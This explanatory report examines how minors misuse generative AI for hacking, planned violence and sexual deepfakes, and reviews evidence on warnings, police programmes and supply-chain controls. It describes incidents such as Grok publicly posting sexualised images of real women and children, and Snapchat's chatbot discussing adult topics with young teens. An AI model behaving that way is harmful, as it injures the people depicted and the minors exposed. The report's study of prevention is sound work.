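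Chatbots seem to help beginners more, although the clearest examples are adults. In May 2024, police arrested a man from Kawasaki who had used several generative AI services to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. He had no background in IT and said he wanted to make easy money, according to *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. That October, a Tokyo court gave him a suspended three-year sentence. In Thailand, a 26-year-old fugitive used chatbots to teach himself hacking, tried to erase his arrest warrants from police databases and later hacked a gaming website, according to the OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026).

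The man from Kawasaki was convicted. As of the latest reports, the Japanese boys had been arrested but their cases had gone no further, except for that of the 17-year-old from Osaka, who was in a juvenile court hearing in July 2026. Given their admissions, the boys probably did most of what the police describe, but a court may still find that they did less or that someone else did part of it.

The known cases probably also make young hackers look more skilled than they are. A 13-year-old beginner who asks a chatbot for help and still can't break into anything does no damage, so the police and the press don't hear of him, and there may be many like him.

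### Chatbots and planned violence

Violence doesn't require programming, so it is even harder to tell what a chatbot contributes. A chat log can prove that a teenager asked about an attack, but proving that the answers influenced him also requires evidence that they taught him something he didn't know or made him more ready to act.

Police arrested a 17-year-old in Sarthe, in western France, for planning terrorist attacks. He had used ChatGPT in his research, including on explosives. The OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks*, an AI-written entry, reports that he and his lawyer both said ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation and planning. The claim is convenient for the defence because it makes him look less guilty.

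JNS, a Jewish news service, also reported the arrest of a 17-year-old in Sarthe over alleged plots against embassies and government institutions. Police found a pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State group at his parents' home. It is unclear whether he is the same boy, but if he is, he had other influences besides ChatGPT. The European Conservative's *French Anti-Terror Prosecutors Charge Teen Over Alleged “Martyrdom” Plot* cites the chief anti-terrorism prosecutor as saying that defendants in French cases linked to Islamist terrorism have been getting younger for "four or five" years. The trend therefore started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or at about the same time.

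In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a 17-year-old with murdering his mother and younger brother. He has pleaded not guilty. The district attorney said he had used ChatGPT to create "fantasy stories", rather like Gothic novels, that seemed to be about his family not surviving. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the district attorney as listing this among other "concerning behaviour". This is an allegation about what the teenager typed, not a claim that ChatGPT encouraged anyone to kill.

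Stories like these are poor predictors because so many people write them. Suppose ten million teenagers use a chatbot, one in a hundred writes a story in which a relative dies, and ten of those writers later attack a relative. If the company reported every such story to the police, 99,990 of its 100,000 reports would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also produce mostly false alarms. The Massachusetts family had better information than the company, since the father told police that the family had hidden knives from the boy.

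Threats against a named target are a better warning. Also in August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a minor who had allegedly used AI to plan an attack on a local school and had posted threats against various groups on Telegram. The police acted on a tip from the FBI, according to the OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026). Some AI companies refer threatening users to the police, but it isn't clear whether the FBI learned of the plan from one of them or from the Telegram posts. If it was the posts, the case is not evidence that monitoring chatbots can catch such plans.

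In some cases the chatbot hardly matters. Five teenagers in Tokyo assaulted a male student, breaking his nose, and demanded ¥150,000 (about $1,000) from him as a settlement. They had asked ChatGPT how much to demand. The OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Set Extortion Amount in Violent Assault by Japanese Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT's output "directly influenced the extortion attempt". It influenced the amount, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT proposed the assault or the demand for money. This case is very different from the French one, and counting both as "AI-assisted violence by minors" hides that difference.

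### What differs from a school deepfake

A request to undress a classmate's photo is always harmful, but programmers constantly ask chatbots to help translate a program from one language to another. The harm in the Bandai case came from the program's purpose. A safeguard against such misuse has to infer that purpose from the code or the rest of the conversation, which will often contain little evidence of it.

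The user's age doesn't help much with this. Refusing to help anyone under 18 with security-related code would be over-refusal on a large scale. It would shut out teenagers training for the sort of competition in which the Osaka boy won an award, and the programmes that steer young hackers to legal work need these teenagers.

The choice of victim is also less personal. The Bandai suspect said he had no grudge against the company and "did it because there were many accounts I could log into". Losing an anime subscription for an evening is a nuisance, far less serious than what happened to the girls in Louisiana or Pennsylvania. But the Kaikatsu attack exposed the data of millions of people, and the total harm could be large if someone misuses their names and addresses.

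Because the victims are strangers, no school counsellor hears about the attack the next morning. The company has to notice it and call the police, who then have to trace it. The Bandai arrest came eight months after the attack and the first Kaikatsu arrest more than ten months after, which is a long time for a 15-year-old. A warning from the chatbot when he asks for help would reach him while he could still change his mind. It might not deter a boy who announces his attacks in advance, but a more careless one would at least learn that he is about to commit a crime.

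Hacking programs, like deepfakes, spread among friends. The Star reports that the Rakuten boys' program reached another teenage boy, who committed a further offence and used the money to fund a group that defamed people online. The Kaikatsu program circulated in a group chat. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old over the Kaikatsu attack. The suspect was in high school when it happened and denies parts of the allegations. Police believe others may have been involved, including a boy who was in sixth grade at the time, according to Jiji Press's *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

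A sixth-grader is 11 or 12. Whatever that boy did or didn't do, a child who receives a finished program can run it without cybersecurity expertise or a chatbot. An AI company can therefore prevent the harm only when somebody asks for help writing the program. After that, only the company under attack can stop it.

Planned violence is closer to the school deepfakes, in that it takes no technical skill and the victims may be people the child sees every day. But refusing the request achieves much less. An image model that refuses to make a picture prevents that picture from existing, whereas a teenager who means to hurt someone can do it without the chatbot's help. The safeguard that matters is a person who takes the threat seriously, finds out whether the teenager has a weapon or a plan, and talks to the family. A false alarm also does more harm than a wrongly refused prompt, because it can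 bring armed police to the home of a child who was writing a horror story.

### What stronger models change for a beginner

The Japanese attacks took place between December 2023 and November 2025, and AI models have become far better at hacking since then. In the Bandai case, the boy found the weakness and ChatGPT helped with the code. The strongest models of late 2026 can do both, and with their safeguards off they can carry out a long attack on a network without human guidance. A teenager with access to such a model would not need any hacking skill.

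The Bandai suspect needed about five years to get from his first programming lessons to the attack, and few children have that much patience. If chatbots made those years unnecessary, hacking would become more like making a fake nude, and how many children did it would depend much less on talent and much more on impulse, boredom and whether the tool refused.

This makes refusals more valuable. If a chatbot refuses, a boy like the one in Osaka can write the code himself, but a beginner can't. The beginner may, however, try another chatbot. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, are only some months behind the best models. A 14-year-old is unlikely to set one up, but he could use a service built on one, as pupils already do with nudify apps. Companies can also use the new models to find and repair their own weaknesses before a teenager finds them,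 though this favours companies with the staff to make the repairs.

So far there is no good evidence on how many unskilled teenagers will attempt attacks using chatbots. If arrests continue to come eight to eleven months after an attack, the first attacks that children carry out with the models of late 2026 will mostly come to light in the second half of 2027.

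## Why adolescents misuse AI and what deters them

The prospect of an arrest eight months after the crime probably deters younger teenagers less than adults, because they give the distant future less weight. In *Age Differences in Future Orientation and Delay Discounting*, Steinberg, Graham and colleagues (2009) asked 935 people aged 10 to 30 to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Participants under 16 were more willing than older ones to take the smaller sum, and they described themselves as less likely to anticipate the consequences of their decisions.

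### Calm and heated decisions

Many psychologists explain teenage risk-taking by two changes that happen at different speeds. The pull of rewards, including the approval of friends, grows quickly around puberty, while self-control develops slowly into the twenties. In the years between, a teenager may reason as well as an adult when calm and still decide badly when excited, angry or around other people.

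The largest test of this idea is *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), which covered 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The ability to think logically reached adult levels at about 16, but the ability to hold back in emotional or exciting situations did so only after 18. The study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up.

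Friends widen the gap in risk-taking between adolescents and adults. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game in which going further earned more points but risked a crash. Some played alone and others played with two people their own age watching. Having peers watch roughly doubled the risks that 13- to 16-year-olds took and raised those of 18- to 22-year-olds by about half, but made no difference to adults aged 24 and over.

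A driving game has no victim, though, and most laboratory effects are smaller. *A Meta-Analysis on Age Differences in Risky Decision Making* (Defoe, Dubas and colleagues, 2015) pooled the experiments and found that adolescents took more risks than adults by 0.37 of a standard deviation. If you picked one adolescent and one adult at random, the adolescent would take the bigger risk about 60% of the time. Adolescents took no more risks than younger children, although the theory predicts a peak in the teens. Outside the laboratory, children may take fewer risks than adolescents because they have fewer chances to do anything dangerous.

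The tasks are worse still at predicting what one person will do. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Scores on the laboratory games barely correlated with what people reported about their own risk-taking, or even with each other. The research is therefore a reasonable guide to designing safeguards for millions of teenagers, but a company or a court can't use it to tell whether a particular boy acted on impulse.

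Some of the known cases don't look impulsive. The two boys in Pennsylvania may have made their first picture on impulse, but they made about 350 across two calendar years. The Rakuten boys ran what amounted to a small business.

### Most young offenders stop

Crime rises steeply in the early teens, peaks in the late teens and falls through the twenties. Criminologists call this the age-crime curve, and versions of it appear in most countries and periods with good records. Most of the fall comes from people who stop offending, and the rest from people who offend less often.

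Even serious young offenders usually grow out of crime. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 teenagers from Philadelphia and the Phoenix area for seven years after a court had found them guilty, mostly of felonies. *Psychosocial Maturity and Desistance From Crime in a Sample of Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Steinberg, Cauffman and Monahan, 2015) reports that only about one in ten kept offending at a high rate. Those whose self-control grew more slowly were more likely to continue.

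Nobody has tracked pupils for seven years after they made sexual deepfakes, because the apps haven't existed that long. The curve may also look different online, where a teenager can offend without leaving the bedroom and a parent may not notice. Still, it would be surprising if most of these pupils kept committing such offences throughout their lives. This is a reason to avoid penalties that last for decades, though it doesn't reduce the harm to girls whose pictures are circulating now.

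### Why pupils make sexual deepfakes

In its 2024 survey, Thorn asked the 24 people who admitted making deepfake nudes to explain why in their own words. A 15-year-old boy wrote "Just to see what it would look like", and a 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. An 18-year-old woman had done it for a dare, and an 18-year-old man said he had been aroused and not thinking straight. Thorn published no percentages because there were so few answers, so the survey shows that these motives exist but not which is most common.

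Status among boys is a harder motive to measure by survey, since few people will write that they did something to impress their friends. *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic* (Williams, 2024) quotes the sociologist Anna Gjika, who studies sexual assault among young people and argues that boys collect and share sexual images of girls to prove their heterosexuality to each other and become more popular. Gjika sees the apps as extending an old form of abuse rather than creating a new one. If so, a boy who can't find an app may share a real picture instead, and blocking the app would prevent less harm than it seems to.

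Other pupils make the pictures for blackmail or, as police suspected of the 17-year-old in Spain, to sell.

These motives call for different safeguards. Curiosity and arousal pass, so a delay of ten minutes may be enough. Teenagers acting on a dare lose face if they give up in front of others. The desire for revenge can outlast any delay, but the boy who wanted it had been bullied himself, and an adult who had dealt with the bullying might have prevented the picture. Someone who sells images will put up with a good deal of inconvenience for the money.

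### Do they know it is wrong?

Some writers argue that the youngest offenders don't really understand what they are doing. *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke*, a Scientific American opinion column by a researcher on AI and child safety, opposes prosecuting two Florida boys aged 13 and 14 on these grounds. It argues that early adolescents may not grasp why deepfake nudes are wrong, because their moral reasoning is still developing. They may see them as a prank, or fail to foresee how far copies will spread.

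The column cites no data for the first claim, and the claim fits poorly with Thorn's finding that most young people consider these pictures harmful and illegal. Even among the youngest respondents, aged 13 and 14, 82% of boys and 90% of girls said that such pictures hurt the person shown. Among all those aged 13 to 17, 78% said it was illegal for a minor to make one of another minor, and 20% thought it was legal. Among the few respondents of any age who saw no harm, the most common reason was that the picture is fake.

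But these answers may reflect disapproval more than knowledge of the law. Almost as many teenagers, 74%, said it was illegal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of an adult, although no US federal law prohibited that at the time. Offenders also may not share the majority's view. If 2% of teenagers make these pictures, all of them could be among the 20% who believe it is legal.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also describes adolescents who make explicit images of peers "often without understanding the full consequences". This claim is more plausible, because a boy can know that a picture is wrong and illegal and still expect it to stay among a few friends. Telling him it is a crime adds little. It would be more useful to tell him that his friends will probably forward it and that the police can find out who made it.

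Ignorance of the law is a better explanation for hacking. Many people who buy denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a rival player offline by flooding the connection with traffic, wrongly believe that this is legal. According to Krebs on Security (2020), many of the websites that sell the attacks, called booters, claim to offer a lawful service, and customers are eager to believe it.

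### Warnings at the moment of temptation

A warning can reach someone seconds before the act, unlike a lesson or a trial. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments with decoy websites. In a randomised trial that Prichard and colleagues published in 2021, people who tried to enter a site offering "barely legal" pornography either went straight through or saw a warning first. Warnings with a deterrent threat halved the number who went on, according to *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a summary by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR.

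Such pornography claims to show adults who look very young, so the visitors were seeking material close to illegal but not illegal in itself. They may have been easier to deter than people seeking CSAM. A later trial by the same team, *Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images* (2022), tested behaviour closer to what pupils do. Its site invited visitors to upload sexual images of women, and warnings again reduced the share who continued. Neither trial was designed to study minors.

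Warnings seem to work less well on hackers. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers let intruders break into decoy computers and showed some of them a warning banner. The banners did not stop intruders from breaking in and had almost no effect on whether they came back. In two experiments the intruders left sooner, but a later study disputes this. Many of the intruders may also have been automated programs, which can't feel guilty or afraid.

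Outside experiments, the largest body of data comes from Pornhub, a legal pornography site. From February 2021, British users who typed a search term associated with CSAM saw a warning. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a chatbot that offered them a confidential helpline and had appeared about 2.8 million times by the end of August 2023. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82% of sessions with a warning had only one. In July 2021, with the warning alone, 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered it. The rate was 80 in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 88 in July 2023, when the site had switched the chatbot off for a month.

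These numbers are encouraging, but they have no proper comparison. The data begin after the warnings did, so nobody knows how many people searched for such material beforehand. The data also count sessions rather than people, so someone who saw a warning, cleared the browser's history and searched again would look like two people who each stopped after one warning. Others may have gone to a different site. Such searches fell further on Google and Bing, by about 67% in a year, after the companies introduced warnings, but they began blocking results at the same time.

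Very few people took up the offer of help. The reThink chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and about 68 calls or chats with the helpline, or roughly one such contact for every 41,000 appearances. If reThink worked, it did so by getting people to stop searching for CSAM rather than to talk to somebody. Many who had come looking for CSAM stayed on the site and watched legal videos instead.

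The data Scanlan and colleagues describe include no ages. Some of the searchers were surely under 18, given that 23% of American teenagers in Thorn's survey had visited a pornography site. A 15-year-old who types "young teen" may be looking for people his own age, which is a different problem from an adult's interest in children. The evaluation can't separate these two kinds of search, so its results may not apply to minors.

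### Adverts for would-be attackers

Police have tried the same idea on young people who search for booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. Booters are the nearest older equivalent of a nudify app, because a subscription costs $10 to $20 a month and using the service requires no skill. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) used Google adverts to tell people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal.

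In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the adverts' effect using decoy servers that record attacks worldwide. During 2017, attacks on targets in the UK and the US had both been growing, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1, so attacks in the UK stopped increasing but did not decrease. The researchers think the campaign mainly put off newcomers, because established customers had no need to search and never saw the adverts. British attacks jumped in August, two months after the campaign ended, and then began to grow again.

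The campaign also targeted the right age group. A later paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), reports that only users aged 16 to 24 saw the adverts and that the whole campaign cost a few thousand pounds. The campaign therefore reached some minors, but no one can separate them from the young adults, and it did not reach children under 16.

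Later campaigns have not repeated this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven of them in the Netherlands, Portugal and the Nordic countries, comparing each with similar neighbours that had no adverts. Five had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal but rose by 29.6% during one Dutch campaign. Seven tests at the usual threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive, so neither result deserves much weight on its own.

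These results don't prove that adverts are useless either. Attacks in Denmark fell by an estimated 26.9%, but even that wasn't statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The servers record the victim's location, not the attacker's, and in one leaked set of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets, only 48% came from the Netherlands. The adverts were aimed at people under 35 or of unknown age. Google puts all minors in the "unknown" group, so we can't tell how many children saw them.

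Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest another explanation for the British result. The NCA was also visiting young people at home while its adverts were running, and the visits may have caused some or all of the effect.

### Home visits and workshops

The visits belong to a programme now called Cyber Choices. NCA officers visit teenagers who have bought an illegal service or spent time on hacking forums, explain the law, and point them to legal uses for their skills. Some teenagers also attend workshops with mentors from the agency and security companies. The agency says about a quarter of the referrals to its prevention team involve booters (National Crime Agency). ITPro's *NCA plots education drive to crack down on children exploring cyber crime* reports that the youngest children referred have been nine. It also describes a plan to replace the "access blocked" page on school networks with one that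 explains the consequences of cybercrime, so that pupils who search for an attack service learn why it is blocked.

A teenager who gets a visit knows that somebody noticed. Collier and colleagues interviewed a man who quit running a booter after American police messaged him. He thought such messages would work better than arrests, particularly with younger people, who would see them as "sort of a second chance". But he is one person, and people who ignored the message are less likely to give interviews.

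There seems to be no good evidence on whether the programme reduces reoffending. The Dutch police have a similar scheme, Hack_Right. *An Alternative Intervention for Juvenile Hackers?* (Schiks et al., 2021) is a qualitative evaluation of it, so it explains how the scheme operated but can't show what would have happened without it.

Most young offenders stop offending without any programme. If only one in ten would have continued, 90% of a programme's participants will stay out of trouble even if it achieves nothing. To detect a reduction from 10% to 5%, researchers would need to randomly assign about 430 young people to the programme and as many to a comparison group. Research that compares diversion with prosecution is stronger, but most of it concerns offline crime.

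Police visits can also harm people who have done nothing illegal. In 2015, British police visited about 50 people who had registered with one booter, although registering was not an offence. Such a visit can frighten a curious 13-year-old away from a career in computing as well as from crime.

### Certainty, friction and dares

Collier and colleagues found that court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, although attacks did fall for some weeks after a few of the sentences. But after the FBI closed several booters and arrested three operators in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. Closing a service affects all its customers on the same day, including those who would ignore a stranger's sentence.

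The same applies to a teenager with a chatbot. A refusal comes immediately and every time, unlike a prison sentence. A longer sentence will hardly influence a boy who expects nobody to find out, or who isn't thinking beyond tonight. Severity could matter more to someone like the Rakuten boys, who had months to consider the penalty, but only if they believed the police would catch them. For companies and schools, a small consequence on the same day probably deters more than a large one a year later. The boys in Lancaster may have concluded from the long delay there that they would face no consequences.

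Friction can reduce misuse even when determined people get past it. In October 2016, HackForums, then the main meeting place for the booter trade, closed the section where booters advertised. The booters stayed open and customers only had to look harder to find them, yet attacks worldwide fell by about 30% for 13 weeks, and attacks on British targets fell by 48% for 15 weeks. The effect wore off as the trade moved elsewhere, so friction needs renewing. It also does little to stop a teenager as persistent as the Bandai suspect.

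Search engines are a promising place for both friction and warnings. Of the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, 53% had found their tool through a search engine, although 71% mentioned social media and a quarter had received a direct link. A warning on a search page would not reach a boy who gets the link from a friend.

Warnings can also make forbidden things more attractive. In *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth* (2009), Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues asked 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 how much they wanted to play invented games. The children wanted a game more when it was labelled as violent or too old for them. The effect may be weaker for a fake nude of a classmate, because it harms someone and a game doesn't, but an "adults only" message could be a poor way to keep a 14-year-old out of a nudify app.

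Moneva and colleagues found that in the Dutch police's first campaign, adverts that mentioned the viewer's friends attracted more clicks than those that threatened punishment. One asked whether players wanted their friends to be unable to play because of a prank. However, clicks don't show whether the adverts changed behaviour. This appeal also relies on friends who disapprove, so it could have the opposite effect among boys who admire each other for having such pictures.

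Boys are most likely to treat a warning as a dare when several of them are looking at one screen and the message is dramatic enough to photograph. A short, dull refusal gives them less to show off. It can state that the requested picture would hurt a real person, that making it may be a crime, and, if true, that the maker is often traced. If there are never any consequences, the boys will find out after two or three attempts and tell their friends.

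## Restricting the tools whatever the user's age

A refusal applies equally to a 13-year-old, a 40-year-old and three boys sharing a phone, so the company doesn't need to know who is asking. Controls further from the user don't depend on knowing the user's age either. For example, an app store that removes a nudify app removes it for customers of every age.

Restricting what a tool can do for every user also protects people who never use it, such as a girl whose classmate uploads her yearbook photo. Age checks, parental controls and under-18 rules depend on who the user is. A working age check would stop the classmate, but not an adult with the same photo. If the tool can't make nude images of real people, neither can use it to make one of her.

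Nudify services also have little reason to check ages, and an operator who ignores the law and the consent of the woman in the photo is unlikely to turn away a 15-year-old. ISD, a London research organisation that studies online extremism and abuse, counted 181 websites that turn photos of real people into sexual images (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). It found that 163 of them seemed to be accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026. Of these, only two verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click "yes", and 100 asked nothing, although British law had required strict age checks on pornography sites since July 2025.

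### The evidence from 1,331 incidents

Jiao and colleagues also argue for controls on the tool, based partly on 1,331 child-related AI incidents they collected. They took 1,143 of these from the OECD's monitor, where an AI writes the entries, and the rest from two smaller databases. After a pilot, two researchers coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. They assigned each incident only one main failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

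Before the discussions, the coders' agreement on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure. Their agreement on whether to flag a plausible worst case that the reports couldn't confirm was 0.58, on a different measure. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional.

| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deployment, design and governance | 779 |
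| Misuse | 297 |
| Technical faults in the model | 196 |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 |

The most common code, with 398 incidents, was violation of contextual norms, as when Snapchat's chatbot discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Coders labeled 228 incidents as malicious use. Even among the 447 incidents of sexualization and sexual exploitation, they chose contextual norms more often than malicious use (138 against 100). Breaches of rules or regulations came third, with 78. Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents.

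That conclusion depends on where the coders drew the line between misuse and other failures, which is debatable. They coded the Almendralejo case, in which Spanish pupils made fake nudes of their classmates, as malicious use. But the app did what its maker built it to do, so another coder could reasonably have blamed the maker. Ding and Suresh criticise safety frameworks that assume a trustworthy tool and a malicious user in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), because with a nudify app "the technology itself is malicious".

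The Almendralejo case is a better argument than the totals for restricting these tools whatever the user's age, because the girls never used the app and only its maker could have restricted the pupils who did. According to ISD's count, such companies rarely check ages.

### Controls when the image is made

A developer can begin by removing CSAM from the training data. Researchers have found it in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images that developers have used to train image models. Removing it is right in any case, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research in which models could still produce CSAM after their developers had filtered the data. A model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to combine the two.

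The most useful rule is to refuse to sexualise any real person. It doesn't require estimating the age of the user or the person in the photo. A rule that protected only minors would depend on guessing ages from faces, and would be least reliable for pupils of 16 or 17, who can easily pass for adults.

Detecting apparent minors in uploads is still worthwhile as a second check, especially for edits that are not clearly sexual. A clothing shop may have good reason to put a model in a swimsuit, but a boy usually has no good reason to do this to a classmate. A company could refuse swimsuit edits of anyone who looks under 25, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. This would catch most 16-year-olds, though it would also block edits of some adults.

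Several standard safeguards don't suit nudify tools. Ding and Suresh point out that filters for forbidden words are no use when the user only uploads a photo. Databases of known abuse images can't detect new pictures. Labels don't help much either, since many nudify tools already mark their pictures as fake.

All these checks also depend on a developer who wants them and keeps control of the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't add a refusal to that copy. Researchers have counted almost 35,000 publicly available variants of image models customised to depict particular real people. In 2025, Civitai, a website where people share customised image models, banned those made to depict real people. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of the banned variants to another platform, according to Ding and colleagues.

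ISD writes that nudify tools are typically built on open models, but Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced which models the services use. Without such a study, it is hard to know which developers could have prevented the pictures.

### Hosts, logins and payments

A nudify service also relies on many ordinary companies, and each of them can refuse to do business with it. Ding and colleagues identified 11 kinds of technology in this supply chain, from training data to payment processors.

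The hosting and delivery companies have the most power over the services, because a site can't operate without them. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attacks, served 104 of ISD's 181 sites, and the hosting company Vercel served another 28. ISD has no evidence that either knew what these customers were doing. If both stopped serving these sites at once, nearly three-quarters of the 181 would go offline, at least briefly.

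Sites that lose a provider could return quickly, since their software is easy to move to another one. Closing a single site achieves even less, because its customers may only have to switch to another site run by the same operator. ISD examined 28 of the busiest sites and found at least 12 groups that seemed to share an operator. But losing a provider can shut a site down for good. MrDeepFakes, a forum and video site with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a provider permanently ended its service and the site lost data.

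Restricting logins is a weaker measure. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, 53 of which let customers sign in with a Google account. Google could withdraw this option, but the sites would then ask for an email address and a password instead. That is a small obstacle, though it may put off a boy who is acting on impulse and doesn't want to give such a site his details.

Payment companies can cut off the operators' income. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, asking them to stop serving sellers of these tools. But ISD found sites that routed card payments through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for the card companies to recognise what the payments are for.

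Blocking payments also does little to stop a pupil from making a first picture. Most services give away one to five images and charge as little as $1 for more. A boy who makes one picture on a dare may never have to pay, while someone who makes hundreds probably will. But these payments fund the free pictures and much of the promotion. One operator claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commissions to people who brought in customers.

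### How makers find the tools

Restrictions on promotion may matter more for beginners, who have to find a tool before they can use it. Of the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, 71% had learned about their tools through social media and 53% through search engines (they could name both). With so few makers, the true share could be anywhere from about half to 85% for social media and from a third to 70% for search, so the survey can't show which is more important.

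Only 3.6% of visits to ISD's ten busiest sites came from social media and 25% from search engines, while over half came directly, for example from people who typed the address or had saved it. These figures don't necessarily contradict Thorn's, because Thorn asked how people first found a tool, while the traffic figures count every visit, including repeat visits by regular customers. A service could get most of its customers from social media but few of its visits that way. Most of the visitors are also unidentified, and many are surely adults.

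The size of the market also depends on the definition. ISD's top ten sites received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. ISD also counted face-swapping sites and general image editors without adequate safeguards, and many of their visitors may have wanted something harmless.

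Social media companies could remove the adverts, and Meta has promised to do so. Yet ISD found that operators had posted one advert more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* identifies four networks of Facebook pages that advertised such services between August 2025 and March 2026. An operator who loses one page can open another with the same pictures and text.

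Paid adverts are only part of the problem. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that the adverts mostly promote smaller services, while the biggest rely on referrals from pornography sites and content creators. On TikTok, ISD found users who received free credits for each video promoting a tool, and one video suggested uploading a picture of "your crush". Removing paid adverts would not affect these videos, which are probably more persuasive to a 14-year-old than adverts are.

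Search companies can remove results or show a warning. When ISD searched for nudify tools, it found links on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo, often through articles ranking the "best" apps. ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of such apps, and all six refused, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Google and Microsoft were therefore supplying through search the information that their chatbots withheld. New articles can replace those a search engine removes, so the company has to keep checking.

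App stores have shown the clearest improvement. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. Both companies removed many of them. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches in June returned none. Apps sold as face-swappers or photo editors can still undress women in photos, and a search for "nudify" won't find them. One app that Indicator saw advertised had Google's "E for everyone" rating, so a parent's age filter would have let it through. To find such apps, the stores would have to test what the apps do with a photo instead of reading their descriptions.

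The last service involved is the platform where pupils share the picture. It can remove the picture and block further copies, but only after somebody reports the picture or the platform's software detects it. Copies remain on pupils' phones, and a pupil can post a slightly altered one.

### What the Grok episode changed

People have used Grok, a mainstream chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as they would a nudify site. In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photos and asking Grok to undress the women, and it posted the results publicly. At one point it was producing over 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to a count cited by Ding and colleagues, and some of the images depicted children. Users didn't need to find a special app, pay anyone or share the images themselves.

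On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying customers. This may have excluded many teenagers without a bank card, but it didn't protect a girl whose picture a paying adult wanted to alter. The limit also covered only one of several ways to use the model, and journalists found that the others were still free. On 14 January the company added safeguards against undressing people. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

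ISD counted over 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, though some of the requests were not sexual. Most of the posts appeared between late December and 11 January. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. The refusals probably discouraged people from asking, but news coverage was also fading. Images from December were still online in late March.

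A large company was thus able to restrict its own tool within days of deciding to. It also had an app store listing, a well-known name and paying customers to lose, which most nudify services don't have.

### Bans in four jurisdictions

The European Union now has the broadest ban. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may sell an image tool only if it has adequate safeguards against such pictures, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The rule covers realistic images of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

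The ban has had little visible effect so far. WIRED reported that Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the ten most popular nudify sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. They could reach nine from at least two EU countries. Eight of the ten removed clothing, and six fully undressed the woman without payment. The only safeguard was a box to tick to confirm consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of the WIRED article. Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". The article appeared within two days of the ban, too soon for any investigation or fine. Repeating the test in six months would be a fairer measure.

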